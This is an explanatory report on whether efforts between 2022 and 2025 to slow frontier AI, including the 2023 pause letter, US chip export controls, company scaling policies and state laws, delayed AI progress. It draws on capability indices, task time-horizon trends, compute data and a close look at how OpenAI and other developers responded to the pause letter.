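# Did efforts to slow frontier AI from 2022 to 2025 buy any time?

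## What it would mean to buy time, and what was tried

Artificial intelligence improved very quickly between 2022 and 2025, and people who feared it could cause a catastrophe tried to slow it down or backed measures that might. They publicly called for a pause, persuaded companies to promise to stop under stated conditions, and argued for laws. The US government, for its own reasons, restricted sales of the best AI chips to China. Advocates of delay often called their aim "buying time", and the question here is whether these efforts bought any.

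The efforts bought very little detectable time among the most advanced models, and somewhat more elsewhere. *Have we already lost?* (2026), by a researcher who had helped to set out the idea behind the company promises, concedes that such promises now seem unlikely to hold. It also notes that the length of task AI systems can complete had kept growing exponentially, perhaps faster than before. The better-supported effects are more modest. Some companies delayed releasing finished models, and the chip controls probably held back Chinese developers. The efforts may also have delayed the most advanced models by a few weeks or months without leaving visible evidence.

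### Three kinds of delay

People use "delay" for different things, and a lot of disagreement about the record comes from mixing them up. The *frontier* is the most capable AI models at a given time and the developers who build them. *Frontier delay* is how much later a given level of capability first arrived anywhere in the world than it would have without the effort in question. *Follower delay* is a setback to developers behind the frontier that does not slow the frontier itself. *Release delay* is the time between finishing a model and offering it to the public, beyond what the engineering required.

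A marathon can illustrate the difference between frontier delay, follower delay, and release delay. In frontier delay, a headwind slows the front-runner and nobody overtakes, so the winning time gets worse. In follower delay, the runner in fifth place loses two minutes shaking out a stone, which doesn't change the winning time. In release delay, the winner finishes on schedule, but the organizers wait an hour to announce it.

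Now suppose the front-runner stops for six minutes with the next runner two minutes behind. The winning time worsens by only two minutes. In AI, the equivalent gap is the *lead*, the number of months the front-runner is ahead of the next developer or country. A developer with a two-month lead that stops alone for six months delays the frontier by about two months, because the runner-up then takes over the front. This assumes that the runner-up keeps its own pace. The delay is longer if the runner-up had been copying the leader's published methods, and shorter if it hires the leader's impatient staff.

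Measuring any of these delays means comparing what happened with the *counterfactual*, or what would have happened without the effort, which nobody can observe. For example, how long a company held back a model depends on how long ordinary testing would have taken. To work out how far export controls set back a Chinese developer, one has to know how far behind it would have been with all the chips it wanted.

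The absence of a pause does not by itself show that nobody gained any time. Suppose the best models would have doubled in some measured ability every six months, and caution at a few companies stretched that to six and a half. Progress would still look steep on any chart, and no company would have stopped, but after two years the models would be almost two months behind where they would otherwise have been. A pause or a slow year does not prove that an effort gained time, either. A company can pause publicly and gain the world nothing because a rival arrives on the original date, and a slow year can result from a chip shortage. An effort can even speed up development if the alarm it raises draws money and talent into the field.

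### How developers make a frontier model

A developer first needs thousands or tens of thousands of specialized chips, wired together in data centers. Researchers try out designs on small models and gather text, code and images. The main training run then takes weeks or months. The chips work through the data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time to improve its predictions.

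*Training compute* is the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is roughly the number of chips, times the speed each one achieves, times the length of the run. Ten thousand chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second will perform about 3 × 10²⁵ in 90 days. With half the chips, the same run would take 180 days. Better algorithms also raise capability, by getting more out of each calculation. Anthropic (2023), which develops the Claude models, defined "scaling" in its first safety policy as raising capability through either more compute or better algorithms.

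After the main training run, developers tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse dangerous requests. This post-training can add a good deal of ability for little money, so when Anthropic set its danger thresholds, it counted what a model could do with extra post-training at less than 1 percent of the training cost. Safety tests, product work and release come last.

Delay can enter at any of these points. A chip shortage causes delay before training starts, and whether it slows the frontier depends on who runs short. The restrictions that the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) applied to China, so the obvious effect to look for is follower delay. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) publicly called for a pause on only the very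 largest training runs. Safety tests on a finished model mostly cause release delay. A company policy can delay both training and release. Anthropic distinguished the dangers of merely possessing a model, which somebody might steal, from the dangers of letting people use it, and promised to pause training or hold back release depending on the danger.

Delaying a model's release can slow AI progress, because an unreleased model earns no money toward the next one and rivals can't study it. But its developer can still use it in-house, including for research, so the frontier can keep advancing without the public seeing it.

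### Why some researchers wanted time

In November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued on the forum LessWrong that 40 to 60 percent of alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, should work on buying time instead. They estimated that about 20 percent were already doing so. They reasoned that a year's delay would give an extra year to the whole field, including its best researchers, who might be 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. The median researcher may therefore do more good by winning time for the best ones than by doing research. They thought time just before the arrival of dangerous systems was worth the most, because the field would be larger, would have nearly dangerous models to study, and could use AI assistants that might make a year of research 5 to 10 times as valuable. A month later, Katja Grace (2022) argued more tentatively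 in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people should at least consider a slowdown. She thought it odd that a community willing to try to design a perfectly safe superintelligence dismissed slowing down as too hard. She allowed that huge efforts might buy only a couple of years, but noted that public opinion and geopolitics can change a lot in that time.

Both posts were mainly about measures short of a dramatic halt, and governments hardly figure in either. Grace counted three things as slowing down: less AI progress in general, a shift of effort from riskier work to safer work, and a stop to some kinds of work until researchers could show them to be safe. Larsen and his co-authors expected most of the effect to come through the culture of a few companies, whose leaders would scale less, publish less and coordinate more if they took the danger seriously and had concrete steps available.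 Publishing matters because developers build on each other's methods. Larsen's post gave the example of PaLM, a Google language model that trained about 15 percent faster because parts of the network ran in parallel. It argued that Google would probably not have used this method if nobody had published it. The sequel, *Ways to buy time*, added outside tests that might persuade a company to hold back a model, and agreements like OpenAI's charter pledge to stop competing with a rival close to human-level AI and help it instead.

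The usual objection was that if careful companies slowed down, careless ones would reach advanced AI first. Larsen considered this trade-off the strongest argument against trying to buy time. He and his colleagues guessed that the leading labs were more than six months ahead of their less cautious competitors. If careful labs slowed down alone, the time they could gain would be roughly the length of that lead at most.

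Grace doubted that the situation was an arms race, and used a toy game to show why. Two players each decide whether to build, which costs one unit. If anybody builds, there is a 50 percent chance that both lose ten units. Otherwise, a player who built alone takes ten units from the other. Against a player who holds off, building is worth minus one on average and holding off is worth zero. Against a player who builds, building is worth minus six and holding off is worth minus ten. So each does best by copying the other, and two players who are both holding off have no reason to start building.

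The result depends heavily on that 50 percent. With the same payoffs, building is always the better move when the chance of disaster is below 45 percent, and never the better move when it is above 90. Grace reported that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent, which would make the game a plain arms race. But in the game, extinction is no worse than losing to the other player, which few people would accept. Grace said she had made up the parameters, and claimed only that the case for racing is far from obvious.

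She also raised the possibility that it may be wiser to save the slowing for later, if only so much is possible and safety research goes better with advanced models to study. She didn't think anyone had settled this. If it is right, a month gained in 2023 was worth much less than a month gained just before truly dangerous systems arrive.

### What people tried

These are the main efforts and measures, in order.

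- 7 October 2022: the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, restricted exports to China of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.
- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published its call for a pause of at least six months.
- 21 July 2023: seven companies agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), on testing, security and openness, with no term about pace.
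- 19 September 2023: Anthropic put the first scaling policy into effect, a set of published rules tying further development and release to safety measures.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which made developers of the most powerful models report to the government.
- 21 May 2024: sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below set thresholds, as announced in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).
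- 1 August 2024: the European Union's AI Act entered into force. Its rules for general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025, according to the timeline of BIPT, the Belgian telecoms regulator.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on advanced AI after heavy industry lobbying, by the account of Keen, in *California Governor Signs Groundbreaking Bill on Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures*.
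- 29 September 2025: Newsom signed a similar bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

It would be wrong to credit or blame one movement for all of this. A safety advocate, as the term is used here, is someone who thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and who supports a measure at least partly for that reason. That takes in Larsen and Grace, nonprofits such as the Future of Life Institute, and many employees of the AI companies. Anthropic was probably the largest employer of the field's talent by 2024, in the estimate of *Have we already lost?*

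Advocates also differed in what they wanted. The first part of *Have we already lost?* (2026) describes a plan from mid-2024 that had little to do with stopping AI soon. Companies would promise to pause if their models became truly dangerous, which would buy some time. Meanwhile, developers would build AI systems good enough to double or triple research productivity, and people would spend that time applying this *AI labor* (research, analysis and other mental work done by AI systems) to the technical and political problems. People had thought least about the last step, and many hoped to improvise it. One reader replied that this was the plan of the circle around Constellation, an AI safety research center in Berkeley, and that others in the field had different plans.

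Officials and legislators had their own aims. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the chip controls by China's weapons programs, military planning and surveillance of its citizens, and did not mention the danger of AI escaping human control. Grace listed reducing the supply of computing power as a way to slow AI that December, so the controls suited some advocates, whatever the Bureau intended. SB 53 had a mixed purpose from the start. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as a way to both protect the public and speed up innovation.

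## Trend measurements: whether frontier AI slowed

If the efforts of 2022 to 2025 had slowed frontier AI by much, the standard measures of AI capability should have flattened at some point after the efforts began. They flattened once, from early 2023 to early 2024, for which there are several possible explanations, and then rose faster than before. A large and lasting slowdown is therefore very unlikely, but the measures are too coarse to show whether the best models arrived a month or two later than they otherwise would have.

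### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test of AI models has a short useful life. At first every model scores near zero, and a few years later every good model scores near 100 percent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, gets around this by combining many tests, or *benchmarks*, into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). Each model has a capability number C and each benchmark a difficulty number D, and a formula predicts how the model will score:

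score = σ(α(C − D))

σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D should score 50 percent. A computer looks for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores at once. Because the benchmarks overlap, models from 2022 and 2025 can share a scale without having been tested on the same benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

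To follow the frontier, Epoch kept only the models that set a new record, which left 17 of the 149 it had scored from December 2021 to December 2025. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend, and the fit was best with the bend on 8 April 2024. The frontier rose 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it.

Epoch also refitted the lines many times on random resamples of the data. The 90 percent intervals are 6 to 11 points a year for the earlier rate and 13 to 18 for the later one. These intervals don't overlap, so the pace probably rose. The date of the increase is much less certain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch did not compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve, so the acceleration may have been gradual.

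A second analysis by Epoch AI, using data up to September 2026, ties the change to *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then the frontier has risen 14 points a year, against 6 for the non-reasoning models that set records between March 2023 and February 2025. When o1-mini came out, the trend line for reasoning models was already almost 5 points above the older line, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. The first analysis couldn't show this jump because its two lines had to meet, so it may have put the bend too early, in April.

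### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with more natural units. It times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Then it runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The model's *time horizon* is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon measures difficulty, and that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model works alone for two hours. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

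Kwa and colleagues (2025) published METR's first estimate in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They put the horizon of the best models at around 50 minutes and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster in 2024. In August, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated a doubling time of around 135 days for 2025 to that point, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically.

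In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced its 170 tasks with a revised set of 228, including more than twice as many that take a person at least eight hours. The doubling times changed too:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row understates the change because METR carried over old results for its three oldest models instead of rerunning them. The two columns cover mostly the same models, but those models' scores changed. On the new tasks, the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 percent and GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, so the line between them became steeper.

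Most recently, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months (about 110 days) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. Because the estimates cover different tasks and periods, the increase from the 89 days in the table doesn't show a slowdown, and the whole list doesn't show one smooth acceleration. But every estimate for models since 2023 is shorter than the original seven months.

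Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked how widespread the acceleration was by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of four measures and testing which best predicted results up to six months later. The ECI, METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks had all sped up. Across these three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fitted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure was WeirdML, a coding benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted it best, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

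The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can therefore train models by automatic trial and error. Epoch cautions that progress in other skills may not have sped up as much. This possible difference matters a lot for forecasting AI's effects on the economy, but less for judging whether the frontier slowed, because even WeirdML showed steady progress.

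### The flat year after GPT-4

In Epoch's more recent data, GPT-4 scored 126.2 on its release in March 2023. The next model to set a record was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which scored 126.5 almost a year later. METR's revised tasks also show little change, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version. The Future of Life Institute published its call for a pause in the month that GPT-4 came out, so someone arguing that the call worked could cite these figures.

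The flat record in the year after GPT-4 is weak evidence of a slowdown, mainly because GPT-4 was so far ahead at release. It sits about 3 points above Epoch's trend line for non-reasoning models, which is half a year of progress, and Claude 3 Opus sits almost 3 points below. When one company makes a big jump and the rest need a year to catch up, the record stays flat even if everybody is working at full speed. The scores are also uncertain. GPT-4's 90 percent interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the true gain over the year could have been several points, and METR's older tasks did show an improvement between the two versions of GPT-4, from 5.4 minutes to 8.5.

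Both series also date a model by its release. If a company finishes a model and holds it back for six months, the record rises six months late. A flat stretch on these charts could therefore result from delayed releases even if development did not slow. It could also result from a chip shortage or the time it takes to prepare a much bigger training run.

### Chips and training runs

If caution had made developers build less, the growth of computing power should have slowed too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used public data on about 500 large AI computing clusters to measure the growth of the leading ones. Their performance increased by a factor of 2.5 a year from 2019 to March 2025, doubling every nine months. The increase came about equally from more chips and better chips, each contributing a factor of 1.6 a year. The largest cluster in March 2025,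 xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and cost about $7 billion.

Training compute has grown even faster, by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. It can grow faster than the clusters because developers can also run a cluster for longer or use a larger share of it.

The cluster data are decent evidence against a large slowdown in investment but poor evidence about short delays. If clusters grow 2.5 times a year, one that opens two months late is 14 percent smaller than the trend would predict for its opening date, and clusters vary by far more than that. The dataset also covers only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. A pause in training might not affect the clusters at all. The six-month pause that the open letter called for would have stopped the largest training runs, but cluster construction could have continued.

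### Why the pace changed

Several developments around the time of the bend could explain it. The most obvious is the arrival of reasoning models, but Epoch points out that this involved several changes within a few months: developers let models do more computation per question, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) after the main training run, and taught models to write out their reasoning. The tests can't separate the effects of these changes.

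Better hardware arrived shortly before the 2024 change. Nvidia's H100 chip spread during 2023, and by July 2024 it made up more than half of the computing performance in the dataset that Pilz and colleagues compiled. Spending grew too. The hardware cost of the leading clusters nearly doubled each year, and companies' share of the total rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI began to speed up AI research in late 2025, which is mostly too late to explain a change in 2024.

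All of this makes it harder to see any effect of the efforts to slow AI. Suppose the frontier was advancing 8 points a year, then new methods and chips added another 8, and caution at a few companies took 1 away. The chart would show the pace rising from 8 points a year to 15, but not that it would have reached 16 without that caution.

### What forecasters had expected

Another way to guess how frontier AI would have progressed without the efforts is to look at what well-informed people predicted before the efforts got going. The best-known set of these predictions comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Specialists and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record on earlier forecasting questions) both answered questions about AI.

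When the institute scored the near-term questions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. For example, superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and the specialists an 8.6 percent chance, that an AI would perform at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. Models also exceeded both groups' forecasts on three academic benchmarks.

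The milestones came earlier than forecasters expected, which counts against the idea that the efforts held AI far below its expected course. But the efforts could still have delayed AI by a few months. The forecasters could have been wrong by years about how fast AI would improve if left alone, and an error that large would hide such a short delay. They also took into account whatever caution and regulation they expected.

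Later forecasts missed in both directions. In 2025 Greenblatt saw a reasonable case for very fast progress, which might have meant time horizons of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as her 80th percentile. Within two months a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her software forecasts much too conservative. These predictions came after the efforts to slow AI had begun, so they can't serve as a baseline. But they show that people who follow AI closely can easily be off by several months even over short periods, an error as large as most of the delays in question.

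### Objections to the measures

The claim that AI sped up assumes that a point on the ECI means the same amount of progress in 2022 as in 2025. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that it doesn't, because benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better but not by how much. The size of the gap on the ECI comes from the S-shaped curve in its formula. If one model scores 27 percent on a benchmark and another scores 88 percent, the curve puts them 3 units apart. A different curve would give a different gap while fitting the data about as well.

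Lewis considers the exact choice of curve a fairly minor problem for the overall picture. He worries more that people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day. If scores on newer benchmarks respond differently to ability than scores on older ones, the index can speed up or slow down without any change in the pace of AI. The ECI and METR's time horizon both changed slope in 2024, which many people take as confirmation that the change was real. Lewis suggests that both might reflect the same measurement error.

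METR's scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly each time the human time doubles. He found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The frontier made the first step between GPT-4 in early 2023 and late 2024, and the second in roughly the following year. On this analysis, progress in 2023 and 2024 was slower than it appears on METR's chart, and the acceleration afterwards was sharper.

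Others doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons projected from ECI scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80 percent, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a serious problem for judging what AI can do in an office, but it matters less for measuring delay, which depends on a measure's growth rate rather than its level. Naam also argues that the internal figure grew more slowly than the projections, but his growth data are from June to October 2026, after the period studied here.

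Lewis's objection does little to weaken the evidence that models kept improving. Dating the arrival of a level of capability only requires ranking models, which Lewis thinks benchmarks do reasonably well. But estimating when that level would have arrived without the efforts to slow AI requires extending a trend line, which depends on the size of each improvement. The objection makes that missing estimate even harder to produce.

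### How small a delay the data could show

If every frontier developer had stopped for six months in 2023 and then resumed the old pace of 8 points a year, the halt would have left the frontier 4 points lower on the ECI. A two-month delay would have lowered it by 1.3 points. The uncertainty about a single model's score can be larger than either effect. In Epoch's first analysis, Gemini 3 Pro, the record holder at the end of 2025, had a 90 percent interval from 151.5 to 158.4, a range of nearly 7 points, or ten months of progress at the old pace. The later analysis narrowed the interval to just under 4 points, which is still almost as large as the effect of the six-month halt.

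A trend line draws on many models, so it is more precise than any one score, but it still can't reliably reveal a delay of six months or less. At 8 points a year, the frontier should gain 16 points over two years. With a two-month delay it gains 14.7, an average of 7.3 a year, and with a six-month halt it gains 12, an average of 6. Epoch's interval for the rate before April 2024 was 6 to 11, so the two-month delay would fall well inside that range and the six-month halt at its lower edge. If the pace had halved to 4 points a year for two years, the drop would have been clear because 4 is well below the range.

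Time horizons are no better for this purpose. METR's revised estimate for GPT-5 is 214 minutes, with an interval of 117 to 480 minutes. The upper bound is about four times the lower, a difference of two doublings, or 14 months of growth at the original rate. For Claude Opus 4.6, the model that upset Cotra's forecast, the interval was 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now calls measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable.

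Even with more precise scores, we could not observe how fast AI would have advanced without the efforts, but we can calculate how fast it would have had to advance for a given delay. When the US announced its chip controls in October 2022, the best model in Epoch's first dataset was GPT-3.5, at about 119 points. By December 2025 the record was 154, an average gain of 11.1 points a year. If the efforts had delayed the frontier by two months, the average without them would have been 11.9 points a year, which nobody could rule out. If they had delayed it by a year, the average would have been about 16, nearly double the actual rate before April 2024. From late 2022 onwards, AI would have had to improve as fast as it actually did once reasoning models came out about two years later.

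## The 2023 pause letter: what companies did in the six months it named

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter requested a six-month pause, a delay too short for trend lines to reveal reliably. But the letter specified an action and a class of model, so it is possible to check what each developer did. Google was almost certainly training a model of the kind covered by the requested pause. OpenAI did not train GPT-5 during those months, which is the best candidate for an effect of the letter, but it probably had other reasons.

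### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute dated the letter 22 March and released it on 29 March. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the labs couldn't arrange that quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. Work on making existing systems safer and more accurate could continue. The letter also asked governments for measures that would take longer, such as a dedicated regulator, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and liability for harm.

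The letter didn't explain how to tell, before training a model, whether it would be more powerful than GPT-4, or who would check. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) suggested measuring training compute and pausing runs above a threshold, but gave no number.

The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and the heads of several nonprofits. On launch day Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, and by 5 May there were 27,565. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. At least three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, also signed. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not, so the people who could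 have stopped a frontier training run had not committed to a pause.

### Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI

At its developer conference on 10 May, six weeks into the period, Google said it was training a new model called Gemini. In December it announced the largest version, Gemini Ultra, and reported higher scores than GPT-4's on most standard tests. Epoch AI's rough estimates of training compute are 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini Ultra and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, so by the Future of Life Institute's measure, the letter called for this run to stop. Google hasn't published the dates of the run. It could have started training Ultra after September, but that would have left barely two months for training, tuning and testing.

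Anthropic announced no pause and released Claude 2 in July. That model was weaker than GPT-4, so the letter probably didn't cover its training. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index, but its release date doesn't show whether Anthropic began training it before or after the six months ended.

Meta could comply without changing anything. Its main model, Llama 2, came out in July with 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which puts its training at 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²), or about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a twenty-fifth of the estimate for GPT-4. A developer this far behind would have lost nothing by complying and might have used the time to catch up. The letter also didn't restrict buying chips, and Parekh, in *OpenAI "is heavily GPU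 limited at present"*, named Meta as probably Nvidia's largest customer that year.

xAI is the oddest case, because Musk was setting up this new competitor at around the time he signed the letter asking others to pause. Parekh relays his boast of having secured over 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for it. When Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in 2026, OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't disclosed the new company when he signed. Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Strictly speaking, he didn't breach the letter's terms, because a new company has a lot of training to do before it passes GPT-4, and xAI's first model, announced in November 2023, was still weaker.

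### OpenAI and GPT-5

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly three times in this period that the company was not training GPT-5. On 13 April he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that an earlier version of the letter had wrongly claimed it was. "We are not and won't for some time," he said, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) reported. On 16 May Senator Josh Hawley asked him at a hearing whether he would pause for six months or longer. Altman replied that OpenAI was not training what would become GPT-5 and had no plans to in the next six months, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. At an event in India in June, he said OpenAI was "nowhere close" to starting, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023).

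If these statements were accurate, OpenAI did not start training its next flagship model for at least the six months the letter requested. But OpenAI decides which model to call "GPT-5", and it was certainly training others. The Information reported that OpenAI engineers began work in late 2022 on a model codenamed Arrakis, which was meant to run ChatGPT more cheaply, and dropped it by mid-2023 because it was less efficient than they had hoped. Arrakis may have been outside the letter's scope, since a cheaper model is not necessarily a more powerful one.

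OpenAI also kept working on GPT-5 itself. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had been working on it since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. TechSpot, retelling the same report in December 2024, said the project was 18 months old, which would mean it started around June 2023. Fanatical Futurist (2025), a weaker source, describes a mid-2023 training run that also tested the new model's design and went so slowly that a full-scale run looked extremely expensive. It calls this run Arrakis, which is hard to reconcile with The Information's dates unless the project had several stages.

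This doesn't show that Altman misled the Senate, because a company can do research and test runs for years before it starts the final training run. But it does show that a pause on final runs might cause little delay. If OpenAI needed a year of preparation after March 2023 before it could train GPT-5, a ban on training until September would not have delayed the model, as long as the preparation continued. The pause would have delayed OpenAI only if the company had otherwise been ready to start a large run during those six months.

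### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI's earlier pace suggests that it wasn't ready to train GPT-5 in the spring of 2023. According to Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, the company released GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, after more than six months of testing GPT-4. At a similar pace, it had no need to be training a successor yet. Altman's April statement also implies that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 when the institute drafted the letter. If so, the letter can't have interrupted a training run, though it could have postponed one. The main contrary evidence is a February analysis by Morgan Stanley, which The Decoder mentions. The bank inferred from Nvidia's financial data that training had begun, which is much weaker evidence than a chief executive's testimony to Congress.

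OpenAI was also short of chips. In late May Altman met about 20 developers and founders in London, and one of them, Raza Habib, published an account that he later took down at OpenAI's request. According to the summary of that account in Kahn (2023), *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout*, Altman said that OpenAI couldn't get enough chips and that this was delaying its short-term plans. For example, OpenAI had promised some users a version of GPT-4 that could read much longer documents, but could offer it to very few of them. Altman's goals for the rest of 2023 were to make GPT-4 faster and cheaper, let it take in more text, and make it easier for customers to adapt. These goals and the shortage amount to much the same explanation, because chips being used to answer customers' questions can't train a new model.

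There were probably technical reasons too. In June Altman said that OpenAI still needed new ideas for GPT-5, and the failure of Arrakis suggests that he meant it. Lack of money is a less convincing explanation. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who signed the letter, pointed out in *What if GPT-5 didn't meet expectations?* that OpenAI had just raised $10 billion and could afford even a $500 million training run.

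Some of Altman's statements suggest that the letter may have influenced OpenAI. Two weeks after it came out, he first announced that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5, and in May he said it had no plans to start in the next six months, the same period the letter had named. In June he listed safety audits among the things that had to come before GPT-5. But he was answering questions about the letter on the first two occasions, and Senator Hawley's question had specified six months, so the match in timing is very weak evidence that the letter affected OpenAI's plans.

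Altman also told the senators that safety was not the reason OpenAI was waiting to train GPT-5. He said that OpenAI saw nothing dangerous enough to stop it from training the next model, and that he wanted tests and audits and "not a calendar clock pause". This is fairly strong evidence, because moments earlier he had cited the long wait before GPT-4's release as a sign of OpenAI's caution. If the company had also put off GPT-5 out of caution, he could easily have said so, and it would have made OpenAI look good. The letter may still have had some small influence inside the company, but judging by the public record, OpenAI would probably have waited without it.

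A training schedule or chip-allocation plan that OpenAI wrote before 22 March 2023 could nearly settle whether the letter delayed GPT-5. If the plan already scheduled GPT-5 for 2024 or later, the letter didn't change the date. If it scheduled a large training run for that summer, and a version from April or May moved the run back, researchers would still need to find out whether the cause was late chips, poor test results or public pressure. Sworn testimony from the people who set the schedule would be nearly as useful. The 2026 trial was unlikely to produce it, because the judge told both sides not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity, as Fortune (2026) reported.

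OpenAI's response to the letter matters because the company was well ahead. No model beat GPT-4 on Epoch's index for almost a year, so if the letter had stopped OpenAI for six months, it could have delayed the frontier by most of those six months.

Even then, the time gained might not have lasted. By late 2024 OpenAI had done at least two large training runs for the new model, each costing around half a billion dollars in computing, and both had fallen short of what its researchers wanted. Microsoft had expected the model in mid-2024, but OpenAI released it in February 2025, under the more modest name GPT-4.5 (Fortune, 2025). If the main obstacles were data and design, starting earlier might only have meant reaching them earlier.

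### What the organizers and signatories wanted

"I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause," Max Tegmark, the institute's president, later said in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023). His main aim was to make people feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down, when many feared being called scaremongers. *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Musk had said something similar in June and that he wanted his view on the record.

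It's reasonable to be a little suspicious of Tegmark's account, since he gave it after the pause had failed to happen. In its FAQs of 31 March, the institute had described its "central hope" as a real pause in which the competing companies would coordinate. But the institute could have hoped for a pause without expecting one, and other signatories' accounts support Tegmark's. Researchers questioned 37 expert signatories and found that many neither expected nor advocated a pause, and that extinction was not their main concern. They did agree that companies were developing and releasing advanced AI too fast. Some wanted to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, and others wanted to alert regulators or the public. Marcus told the Senate that he had signed "spiritually, not literally", and that he would rather hold back the release of models to huge numbers of people than the training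 of GPT-5.

Some of the letter's prominent supporters didn't take its demand for a pause seriously, and companies deciding whether to do so could see that. This makes the letter look better as publicity but worse as an attempt to gain time.

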